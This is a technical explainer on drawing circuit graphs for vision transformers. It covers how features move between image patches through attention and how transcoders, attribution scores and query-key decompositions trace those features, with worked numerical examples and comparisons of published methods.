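# How circuit graphs of vision transformers represent features that attention moves between image patches

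## What a circuit graph of a vision transformer has to show

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into squares, turns each square into a vector and exchanges information between the vectors over many layers to classify the image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), taking it almost unchanged from language models. A circuit graph is a diagram of the part of such a network that produces a given output. Its nodes represent pieces of internal activity, such as the response to a wheel, and its edges represent the influence of one piece on another. Researchers draw these graphs to find out why a model classified an image as it did, and whether it relied on something irrelevant, such as graffiti in pictures of freight cars.

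Most methods for drawing circuit graphs come from work on language models, where a test sentence may have fewer than ten words. A vision transformer represents an image as about two hundred vectors, and much of the important computation consists of moving information between them.

### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch (16 × 16 × 3) into a vector of 768 numbers. The model then adds a learned position embedding, a vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

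The results are the patch tokens. The model puts one more vector in front of them, the class token (CLS), which does not come from any square of the image and starts out the same for every image. That makes 197 tokens. The classifier at the end reads only the class token.

In between lie 12 layers. Each has an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small two-layer network), and each block adds its output to what is already there:

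$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here MSA is the attention block and LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector. Each block only adds to a token's vector, so the vector is the sum of its starting value and all the earlier blocks' outputs at that token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this sum the residual stream. What a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

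The MLP and the normalization process each token separately, with the same weights for every token. Only attention moves information between tokens, so anything the class token holds about the image arrived through attention. In ViT-B/16, the 12 heads of each attention block work in parallel and add their outputs separately. For every token, a head computes weights over all 197 tokens and adds a weighted mixture of what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head computes where to read separately from what to copy. One head therefore has 197 × 197 = 38,809 attention weights for a single image, and the model's 144 heads have about 5.6 million.

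### Features in place of neurons

Single neurons make poor nodes, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Builders use features instead: directions in the space of activations, each of which ideally stands for one thing. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the TopK form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, the encoder and decoder are

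$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The input x is the residual stream at one token. The encoder scores x against every feature, TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder rebuilds x as x̂, a weighted sum of the directions of the k remaining features. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The autoencoder has many more features than x has numbers. For example, in *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders with 49,152 features for the 768-number vectors of CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions.

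Features in vision transformers are reasonably interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and annotated 6,600 features by hand. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 outsiders found features easier to interpret than neurons at every depth, though the middle layers were harder to interpret than the early and late ones. One feature in the first layer fires on L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but not on the same corners split across several patches. A feature in layer 5 fires on the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

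A single autoencoder normally serves all patches of a layer. If it also covers the class token, a wheel feature in a model with 196 patches has 197 activations on one image, most of them zero. The patch activations form a map of the feature over the image. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained theirs on individual patch vectors, which let them change a feature locally and observe the effect on the output. Anyone building a circuit graph has to decide how to represent each feature's map.

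The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, and the difference x − x̂ still influences later layers, so a careful graph includes it as an error node. In the residual replacement work, the autoencoders had to leave less than 15% of the variance unexplained, but an error within that limit can still have a good deal of influence that no named feature explains.

An autoencoder describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. Transcoders fill part of that gap. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide, sparse layer to take the input of an MLP block and reproduce its output:

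$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a penalty on the size of the activations. Each feature now has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it writes into the residual stream. At a single token, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is the activation of i times the dot product of i's decoder vector with j's encoder vector. If the activation is 3.0 and the dot product 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. The dot product comes from the weights alone and holds for every image. (The calculation treats layer normalization as a plain rescaling.)

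Transcoders also work in vision models, within limits. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the MLP outputs of two CLIP models from the sparse features of the same and earlier layers, and recovered between 89% and 95% of the variance in most settings. The graph again needs error nodes for the remainder, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also includes them. Transcoders replace MLP blocks but not attention, and the simple dot product above applies only while the information stays at one token.

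### Nodes, edges and scores

In the language-model graphs of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a node is one feature, or one error term, at one token position. The equivalent for images is a per-patch node, such as the layer 6 wheel feature at the patch in row 9, column 4. A pooled node instead combines a feature's activations over all tokens, for instance by averaging.

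To measure the effect of a node exactly, one replaces its activation with a baseline value, runs the rest of the model again and records how far the output moves. The output is usually a logit, the score of a class before the model turns scores into probabilities. This costs one run per node. Attribution patching is the cheap substitute. It multiplies the gradient of the output m with respect to the activation a by the difference between the baseline and the actual value:

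$$\text{effect of replacing } a \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\mathrm{baseline}} - a)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for all nodes at once. For an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d, the residual replacement work uses

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose a wheel feature has activation 4.0 at some patch and a median of 0.5. One extra unit of it raises a truck feature at another patch by 0.2, and one extra unit of the truck feature raises the logit for "truck" by 0.6. The edge score is 0.6 × 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.42 logits.

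Published scores are not all defined the same way. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the upstream activation by the gradient of the downstream feature with respect to that activation. This implies a baseline of zero and leaves out the downstream feature's effect on the output. With the numbers above, the score would be 4.0 × 0.2 = 0.8, in units of the truck feature's activation. The sign also varies, because Marks and colleagues subtract the actual value from the baseline, which gives a feature that helps the output a negative score. Anyone who publishes a graph should state the baseline, the sign convention and the quantity whose change the score measures.

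A baseline is harder to choose for images than for text. Marks and colleagues can compare "The teacher" with "The teachers", changing only one word. An object in an image spreads over many patches, and blanking them out produces a picture unlike anything the model saw in training. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses images in which one program has cut out the object and another has filled the hole with plausible background.

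Attribution patching estimates a node's effect from the gradient at its current activation, so the estimate is inaccurate when the model's output doesn't change linearly between that activation and the baseline. In a small language model, Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Using gradients from ten points between the activation and the baseline largely corrected this but required more computation. Vision transformers are also prone to noisy gradients, and in the residual replacement work, correcting for the noise made a clear difference to how much of the model's output the circuits preserved.

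### The size of the full graph

With k = 32, one of the settings Gao and colleagues used, one layer of ViT-B/16 has 197 × 32 = 6,304 active per-patch nodes. Each could influence every active node in the next layer, so there are 6,304², or about 40 million, candidate edges between two adjacent layers and about 437 million across the 11 steps of a 12-layer model. If the graph also records which of the 12 heads carried the influence, the count between two adjacent layers rises to about 477 million. Transcoder graphs are larger still because a later layer can read directly from any earlier one, so 12 layers make 66 pairs instead of 11.

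For vision, 32 active features per patch is low. Joseph and colleagues counted more than 500 per patch in ordinary autoencoders for CLIP-B/32, which has larger patches than ViT-B/16. Their TopK autoencoders, with 64 or 128 active features per patch, still had features that mixed several meanings. The table applies settings from four papers to the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16.

| Active features per token | Setting used by | Active nodes in one layer | Candidate edges to the next layer |
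|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Gao and colleagues (language) | 6,304 | 40 million |
| 64 | Joseph and colleagues | 12,608 | 159 million |
| 128 | Chatzoudis and colleagues | 25,216 | 636 million |
| 1,024 | Ding and colleagues | 201,728 | 41 billion |

Only one in 197 candidate edges joins two nodes at the same token. At k = 32, that is about 200,000 edges. The other 39.5 million can exist only if attention carries information from one token to another.

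Most candidates probably score close to zero, but a builder has to score them to know. The direct method needs a separate backward pass for each downstream node, or 6,304 passes per layer at k = 32. In the residual replacement work, summing over tokens cut the calculation to seconds per image, about 200 times faster. Someone then has to read the resulting graph. Marks and colleagues annotated an 86-node circuit by hand for one grammatical task.

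### Four questions

A builder has to cut the graph down, and the cuts decide what a reader can still learn from it. For each step in which attention takes part, a complete graph would answer four questions:

- Which feature was moved?
- At which patch was it?
- Which head moved it?
- To which patch, or to the class token, did it go?

In the residual replacement work, the graph for one image links the class "freight car" to a feature in layer 10, and that feature to three others in layer 9, for graffiti, container and wheel. When the researchers switched off spurious features such as the graffiti one, the model got better at telling real objects from images with only the misleading cue, and its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. But the nodes are averages over all tokens and the edges skip the attention blocks, so the graph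 shows which features are involved but not which patches they are in or which attention heads move them. A fuller graph might show, for example, that head 3 of layer 10 moved the graffiti feature from the patch at row 8, column 5 to the class token. Ding and colleagues also average over patches and lose the same information.

Żukowska and colleagues object that earlier vision circuits show which information a model encodes but not how the model routes it. Their nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and their edges are the connections between these through the residual stream. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has roughly 2,000 such edges, few enough to test one after another. The resulting graph can show that a head matters for recognising zebras, but it doesn't represent individual features or patches, so it cannot show whether the head carried information about stripes or grass,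 or which patches that information came from.

### Why convolutional circuits had it easier

Researchers drew circuits of image models before vision transformers existed, and position was much easier to represent in them. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small region of the layer below and applies the same weights wherever that region lies. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two such layers as an array with four axes: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. For any pair of input and output channels, the weights form a small picture of how the input feature affects the output at each relative position. The paper's car neuron responds to car windows above wheels, and its weights encode that arrangement for every image and every place in the image. The graph needs only one node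 per channel because the edge already contains the spatial offset.

This is less clear over several layers, since Voss and colleagues found cases where excitation and inhibition cancel in the multiplied weights although both occur in practice. Still, the window limits how far information can move in one step. A vision transformer has no such window. Each head computes its attention weights separately for each image, so the same wheel feature can move to the next patch in one photograph and to the opposite corner in another.

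## Tracing a feature from one patch to another through attention

A head computes new attention weights for every image, but those weights are known once the model has processed the image. Builders of circuit graphs therefore freeze attention by recording the weights during the forward pass and treating them as constants when they compute edges. Elhage and colleagues used this approach to analyse language models. With constant weights, a head is a linear map, so the effects of different upstream features add up. The resulting graph shows what information moved and where it went, but not why the head attended there.

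### The edge between two patches

Take a wheel feature i at patch p and a truck feature j at patch q, both from transcoders, with j one layer above i. The wheel feature affects the truck feature in three steps:

1. The wheel feature adds its decoder vector $d_i$, multiplied by its activation $a_i(p)$, to the residual stream at p.
2. In the attention block of the next layer, head h reads from p with attention weight $A^h_{q\leftarrow p}$. It multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix $W^h_{\mathrm{OV}}$, its value-output path (OV), and adds the result to the stream at q.
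3. The truck feature's encoder vector $e_j$ reads the stream at q by a dot product.

Multiplying these together and adding up the heads gives the per-patch edge:

$$E(i,p \to j,q) = a_i(p)\sum_h A^h_{q\leftarrow p}\,\left(e_j^\top W^h_{\mathrm{OV}}\,d_i\right)$$

The formula follows the derivation of Dunefsky and colleagues for language models, with patches in place of words. The term in brackets, the OV match, measures how strongly the truck feature responds to what the head copies from the wheel direction. It comes from the weights alone, so only the activation and the attention weight change from image to image.

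Suppose one head has an OV match of 1.5 for this pair of features. At one patch the wheel feature has activation 2 and q reads from the patch with attention 0.3, so the contribution is 2 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.9. At another patch the feature has activation 4 but q reads with attention 0.05, so the contribution is 4 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.3. A heat map of the feature's activations would be brighter at the second wheel, even though the first contributes three times as much. An attention map can also mislead, because a patch with attention 0.6 contributes nothing to this edge if the wheel feature is inactive there or if the head's OV match for the pair is zero.

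Two heads can also contribute to the same edge with opposite signs. If a second head reads from the first patch with attention 0.2 and has an OV match of −1.0, it contributes −0.4 and reduces the edge from 0.9 to 0.5. The total alone doesn't show this cancellation, so it is worth storing each head's contribution separately.

The formula leaves out layer normalization, which divides each token's vector by a measure of its spread. Freezing it means keeping the divisors the model computed for this image. Two of them affect the edge, one at p before the attention block and one at q before the MLP. If the divisor at one patch is twice as large as at another, the same activation contributes half as much at the first patch. Omitting the divisors can therefore rank the patches' contributions in the wrong order.

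A builder often wants to know which patches matter before asking which features do. The vector $(W^h_{\mathrm{OV}})^\top e_j$ is the direction in a patch's residual stream that activates j through head h. Its dot product with the whole residual stream at p, multiplied by the attention weight, is the total contribution of p to j through that head. Plotting this total for all 196 patches on the 14 × 14 grid gives a source map for the truck feature. The builder then needs to split the contributions into features only for patches with high totals. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses the same total in language models to measure how much earlier tokens contribute to a feature through one head.

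### When the feature stays at its patch

If p and q are the same patch, the feature contributes directly through the residual stream and usually also through the patch's attention to itself. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.4 between decoder and encoder, the direct contribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.1 and an OV match of 1.5, attention adds 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, for a total of 1.1.

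The graph should list the two amounts separately because the direct connection will appear wherever the wheel feature fires, while the 0.3 will disappear in an image where the patch attends elsewhere.

### Paths over several layers

The wheel and truck features may also lie several layers apart. Between the MLP of layer 4 and the MLP of layer 7 there are three attention blocks, and in each of them information can stay where it is or move through a head. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the total effect as a sum over all such paths. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and the OV matrix. A path that goes from p to an intermediate patch r and on to q contributes

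$$a_i(p)\;A^{h_1}_{r\leftarrow p}\;A^{h_2}_{q\leftarrow r}\;\left(e_j^\top W^{h_2}_{\mathrm{OV}}W^{h_1}_{\mathrm{OV}}\,d_i\right)$$

Suppose a feature with activation 2 passes through two attention heads whose attention weights are 0.3 and 0.5. If the match for the two OV matrices together is 2.0, the path contributes 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.6. The attention weights are scalars and can be multiplied directly, but the match has to be computed from the product of the two OV matrices, not by multiplying the matches of the individual heads.

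In ViT-B/16, about 67 million paths lead from one patch to another through three attention blocks. A single backward pass from the truck feature at q sums them without listing each one, provided that attention weights, normalization divisors and MLP outputs are held constant. The same pass gives the edges from every earlier feature at every patch. Because the computation between the features is then linear, the result is exact for the frozen model, whereas attribution patching through a nonlinear model only gives an estimate.

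The result can be checked, because the truck feature's preactivation (its value before ReLU or TopK) must equal the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant from the biases. If two wheel patches contribute 0.9 and 0.3, other features 0.5, the error nodes 0.4 and the biases −0.3, the preactivation must be 1.8. If the model's actual value is 2.6, the code has left out a contribution.

An edge computed with a backward pass shows which feature moved and between which two patches, but not which heads moved it or which patches it passed through on the way. Dunefsky and colleagues keep the heads by making them nodes in the graph. Their algorithm starts at the target feature and extends paths backwards one step at a time, keeping only the highest-scoring paths at each step. It then merges the remaining paths into one graph. Because it drops low-scoring paths, it can miss an influence spread across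 many weak ones.

A path can also pass through another feature. If the wheel feature at p adds 0.9 to a chassis feature at r, and each unit of the active chassis feature adds 0.5 to the truck feature at q, this path contributes 0.45 to the truck feature. The graph shows the path as two edges with the chassis feature's node between them.

### Why MLP blocks get in the way

This arithmetic depends on transcoders. If a builder instead uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the wheel feature is in the stream before a block and the truck feature is in the stream after it. Freezing attention makes the attention half of the block linear, but the MLP remains nonlinear, and how its neurons respond to the wheel direction depends on everything else in the stream at q. The builder therefore has to compute the edge with a gradient through the whole block, which holds only for small changes around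 the current image. In another image, the edge between the same two features can differ even if the attention weights are identical.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether Polish surnames always do.

A transcoder feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream after one MLP, and the next feature's encoder reads the stream before a later MLP. Only attention and addition lie between them. The MLPs in between do not interrupt this route, because their transcoder features and error terms are separate nodes. Another drawback of residual-stream autoencoders is that the stream carries features forward, so a wheel feature in one layer can reappear almost unchanged in the next. The strongest edge may then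 show only that the feature persisted.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) uses transcoders for the MLPs of the language model GPT-2 and autoencoders for the outputs of its attention blocks. One example is a feature that fires on text inside square brackets. In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier feature for opening brackets contributes 104.1% of the later feature's activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". These shares can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket feature's contributions pass through a single head. The same head also moves a feature for closing brackets, which lowers the activation after the inner bracket has closed.

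Negative edges therefore belong in the graph. Ding and colleagues trace only positive edges in their circuits for image encoders, so those circuits cannot show one feature suppressing another.

### Recursive attribution without transcoders

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, had found a way to trace features backwards through attention without transcoders. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of all the heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small, placed end to end. The encoder vector of each feature then consists of one slice per head, so its preactivation splits into one term per head. With attention frozen, each term splits again by source token. The method, recursive direct feature attribution, repeats this split through earlier layers:

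1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some token.
2. Find the source tokens that contribute most to it.
3. Split the residual stream at one of these tokens into features, using a second autoencoder.
4. For one of those features, find which earlier attention and MLP blocks wrote it.
5. If an attention block did, split its output into attention features and start again from there.

In one example, a layer 10 feature is active at the end of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The word "is" contributed 0.52 to this feature and "friend" 0.31, but "Dave" only 0.11. One of the features at "is" led back to a layer 2 attention feature that fires on words following "Dave". The model had first copied information about Dave to "is" and then moved it from there to the end of the sentence. Similarly, in an image, a patch of road may be the largest direct source of a truck feature because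 an earlier head copied information about a wheel to that patch.

The example also shows a limit of the method, which cannot trace contributions through an MLP. The layer 5 MLP contributed most to the feature at "is", with a score of 3.14, but the researchers could follow only the second-largest contribution, 2.61 from the layer 2 attention block. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis*, a forum post on the same work, suggests using MLP transcoders to solve this problem. At "is", the autoencoder's error also contributed 0.13 to the layer 10 feature, more than any named feature.

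### Published graphs that keep positions

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs of this kind for language models, using transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. Each feature node belongs to one layer and one position in the text, and other nodes represent the input tokens, the transcoder errors and the possible outputs. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a separate path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its initial. Attention heads carry the information between positions through their OV paths.

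When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each graph, they therefore add the transcoder errors back so that the outputs match exactly, but they caution that the mechanisms may still differ. They then prune the graph, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

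The method carries over to images with one change. In these language models, a word attends only to itself and earlier words, but an image patch attends to all patches, so edges can run in any direction across the image. Edges still run only from earlier layers to later ones, so the graph has no loops.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* made this change for Gemma 3 4B, a model that answers questions about images. A vision transformer called SigLIP encodes the image, and a language decoder reads the result together with the text. SigLIP cuts the image into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, which the model pools into 256 image tokens before the decoder reads them. The researchers trained transcoders only for the 34 decoder layers. Each node in their graphs has a layer and a position, but an image token enters the graph as an already computed vector. Each token stands for 16 patches, and by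 then SigLIP's attention has had many layers in which to mix information from across the image.

The researchers examined SigLIP with attention rollout, averaging the attention matrices of the most focused heads in each of the last few layers and multiplying the averages together. Rollout ignores the OV path, so a patch can get a high score regardless of what the heads copy from it. The researchers report that the maps sometimes fail to pick out the relevant region. After computing the graph, they grouped features with similar functions by hand and summed the edges between groups, so one node in the final circuit can combine several image tokens. The circuits predict some effects of interventions in the decoder. When the researchers suppressed the Mars features in a picture of Mars and activated the Earth features from another circuit, the answer changed to Earth.

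In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) used the same model and also did not trace the image encoder. They matched each image token to its pixel coordinates and summed the scores at each token across all features and layers. In their examples, removing the ten highest-scoring patches lowered the probability of the target word more when the scores came from transcoders than when they came from autoencoders. When questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" were paired with an irrelevant picture, removing the top patches made almost no difference. These tests support the ranking of image tokens, but they do not show how information reached those tokens inside the encoder.

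In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) came closest to the kind of per-patch graph needed for a vision transformer. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in steps. The model uses 1,024 tokens for image patches and 512 for text, and the two kinds exchange information through joint attention. They trained transcoders for both kinds of token in the first 16 blocks. With attention and normalization frozen, one formula covers edges from patch to patch, from text to patch and from patch to text.

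Each DifFRACT graph explains one feature at one position and denoising step. Running a backward pass for every node would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly expands the nodes with the most influence on the target, for up to 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. The graph for a target at an image patch has a median of 10,356 nodes. The researchers then sum each feature's nodes over positions, which reduces the number of nodes to about a twelfth. They store a map of each feature's activations, so a reader can still see where the feature was active, but the summing removes how much each patch contributed.

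In the pruned graphs for image patches, named features account for 46% of the target's preactivation (excluding the constant part), error nodes for 30% and the model's inputs for 12%. Named features account for 84% for text tokens, so the method explains image patches considerably less well.

Experiments support the features in these graphs. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two of four denoising steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. This fits the graphs, in which text supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. But the researchers changed each feature at every position at once, so the experiments test which features matter and when. They don't test whether an edge between two particular patches is correct.

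Two groups worked inside image encoders. Ding and colleagues averaged over patches, while Chatzoudis and colleagues kept the tokens separate but reconstructed each token's MLP outputs only from features at the same token. Any information that attention moved to a patch is already in that patch's vector when their encoder computes features from it, and the scores do not show which patch the information came from.

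| Work | Part of the model with feature nodes | Image positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Language model | None, text only |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Language decoder | 4,096 patches pooled to 256 tokens before the graph starts; features later grouped by hand |
| Damianos and colleagues | Language decoder | Scores summed for each image token |
| Mazur and colleagues | First 16 blocks of an image generator | Separate while building the graph, summed afterwards |
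| Ding and colleagues | Image encoder | Averaged over patches |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | Image encoder | Separate, without edges between patches |

None of the six has both feature nodes at single patches inside an image encoder and edges between those nodes through the encoder's attention heads. Size alone does not rule out such a graph, since ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and Mazur and colleagues handled 1,536. The quality of the transcoders may be a greater obstacle. Chatzoudis and colleagues could replace MLPs with transcoders without losing accuracy mainly in the later layers, or when they replaced only the outputs at the class token. At patch tokens in earlier layers, the error nodes would probably carry a substantial part of the signal.

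## Explaining why one patch attends to another

A graph with frozen attention shows that a head copied the wheel feature from patch p to patch q, but not why q attended to p rather than to the other 196 tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts in language models. For example, one model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the frozen graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. The edge shows that the model copied the name, which anyone could guess, but not how it found the right word to copy.

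A frozen graph can also leave out an important feature. Suppose a head attends to patches with wheels but copies only their colour. The wheel feature determines which patches the head attends to, but its OV match is zero, so it has no edge.

### The score as a sum over feature pairs

An attention head turns each token's normalized residual stream into a query vector and a key vector. The query-key (QK) score for token q attending to token p is the dot product of q's query and p's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. Heads in ViT-B/16 have 64 dimensions, so the divisor is 8. A softmax then converts q's scores for all 197 tokens into weights that sum to one.

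Queries and keys are linear in the normalized stream. If the stream is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, as Ge and colleagues showed for GPT-2. Write m for a feature at the reading patch q and n for a feature at p. With normalization frozen, the score is

$$s^h_{q\leftarrow p} = \sum_{m,n} a_m(q)\,M^h_{mn}\,a_n(p) + \sum_n \beta^h_n\,a_n(p) + \sum_m \gamma^h_m\,a_m(q) + c^h + \text{error terms}$$

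The QK match $M^h_{mn}$ depends only on the weights and measures how much feature m at the reading patch raises the head's attention score for a patch containing feature n. The β term is a bias, the score that feature n adds regardless of what the reading patch contains. The γ term and the constant c are the same for every patch that q could read from, so they cancel in the softmax and the graph can omit them. The error terms come from the error nodes at the two patches.

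A breakdown of the attention score needs separate terms for position. Ge and colleagues keep the position embedding as its own part of the stream, next to the features that earlier blocks wrote. But in deeper layers, attention and MLP blocks have also written information about position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) estimates the position part of the activations by averaging them at each patch position over 5,000 ImageNet images, then subtracting the overall mean. The content part is whatever varies from image to image. The score then splits into content-content, content-position and position-position terms, plus terms that involve the mean.

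Suppose a cab feature has activation 2 at q, a wheel feature has activation 2 at p, and their QK match is 0.15. The pair contributes 2 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.6. If the wheel feature's β is 0.2, the bias adds 0.4, so the wheel feature contributes 1.0 in total. Position adds 0.7, and other features and errors add 0.3, so the score is 2.0.

Both kinds of term occur in GPT-2. Ge and colleagues studied a head that copies the "M" of "WebM" when "Web" appears a second time. The largest contributions to its attention score pair a "Web" feature at the reading token with a feature at the earlier "M" that fires when the previous token was "Web". The head that moves the bracket features they studied attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias.

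### Competition between patches

The softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so lowering one patch's score raises the weights of the others. If three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 1, and we ignore the other tokens, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Removing a key feature that adds 1 to the first patch's score makes all three scores equal, and each weight becomes 0.33. The head now gives 57% more weight to each of the other two patches, although nothing in them has changed.

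Frozen-attention edges don't show how a feature changes the attention weights. Suppose the first patch receives an attention weight of 0.576 and the second receives 0.212. If a wheel feature at the first patch adds 3.0 to the truck feature per unit of attention, and a window feature at the second patch adds 2.0, the two edges are 0.576 × 3.0 = 1.73 and 0.212 × 2.0 = 0.42. According to the frozen graph, deleting the wheel feature would leave the window's contribution at 0.42. In the model, the deletion would also raise the second patch's attention weight to 0.333, so the window's contribution would rise to 0.333 × 2.0 = 0.67.

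Only differences between patches matter. A feature that raises every patch's score by 1 leaves all the weights as they were, however large its contribution looks in a list. For any two patches p and r,

$$\ln\frac{A^h_{q\leftarrow p}}{A^h_{q\leftarrow r}} = s^h_{q\leftarrow p} - s^h_{q\leftarrow r}$$

The right-hand side splits exactly into contributions from feature pairs, so a builder can use them to explain why q attends more to p than to r, for instance when comparing the wheel patch with a patch of road. The attention weight of 0.58 can't be split exactly in this way, because it depends on all the scores at once.

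Using gradients to estimate the effect of removing a feature is risky. The estimate is good in the example above, where it predicts a fall from 0.58 to 0.33. But if the scores are 8, 1 and 1, the first weight is 0.998 and barely responds to small changes. If we remove a feature that adds 7 to the first score, the gradient predicts a fall to 0.985, while the true weight drops to 0.33. Attribution patching, which relies on gradients, will therefore underrate the features that most strongly focus a head's attention.

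Kamath and colleagues compute the feature pairs at all positions, including those that lower an attention score. They still have to inspect these pairs by hand to find out which patches received less attention and why.

### Adding the explanation to a graph

An edge between two patches needs to be annotated with how much each head contributed to it and, for the main heads, which feature pairs produced the attention. Suppose one head contributes 1.73 to an edge and another contributes −0.40, for a total of 1.33. As shares of that total, the contributions are 130% and −30%. As shares of the sum of their absolute values, 2.13, they are 81% and 19%. Both conventions are reasonable, but the graph has to be labeled with the one it uses.

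The split over heads is simple when only one attention block lies between the two features. Over several layers, a single edge adds up too many paths to list. Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to force every edge through a single attention block:

- replace the attention layers with transcoders that work across several tokens;
- add autoencoder features for each attention block's output as nodes;
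- use autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer.

They chose residual-stream autoencoders because reconstruction errors built up across layers with the other two, until error nodes dominated the graph. But with residual-stream autoencoders, edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly generic features at "banana" feed the features behind the answer, and the differences between them don't explain why the answers differ. The explanation is in which heads carry the edge, with one set carrying it in the yellow case and another in the red case. The QK terms show that the pair of yellow and banana raises the first set's scores and lowers the second set's, while the pair of red and banana does the reverse. Weakening a yellow feature and strengthening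 a red one in the queries of these heads shifted attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The features in such a pair are also nodes, so a builder can trace them back through earlier layers in the usual way. A head's label should describe only what the head does on that image. Kamath and colleagues name heads by what they do on one prompt and don't expect that to be their only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers an interactive tool for looking more broadly at what a head does in a language model.

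### The cost with 197 tokens

With 32 active features per token, one query-key score has 32 × 32 = 1,024 feature pairs, not counting bias and error terms. Explaining why a query token attends to one patch over the others requires its scores with all 197 tokens, or about 202,000 pairs. Doing this for every query token in all 144 heads would require about 5.7 billion pairs. It makes sense to prune the graph first and then explain only the main heads on the remaining edges, since computing 202,000 pairs for each takes little compute.

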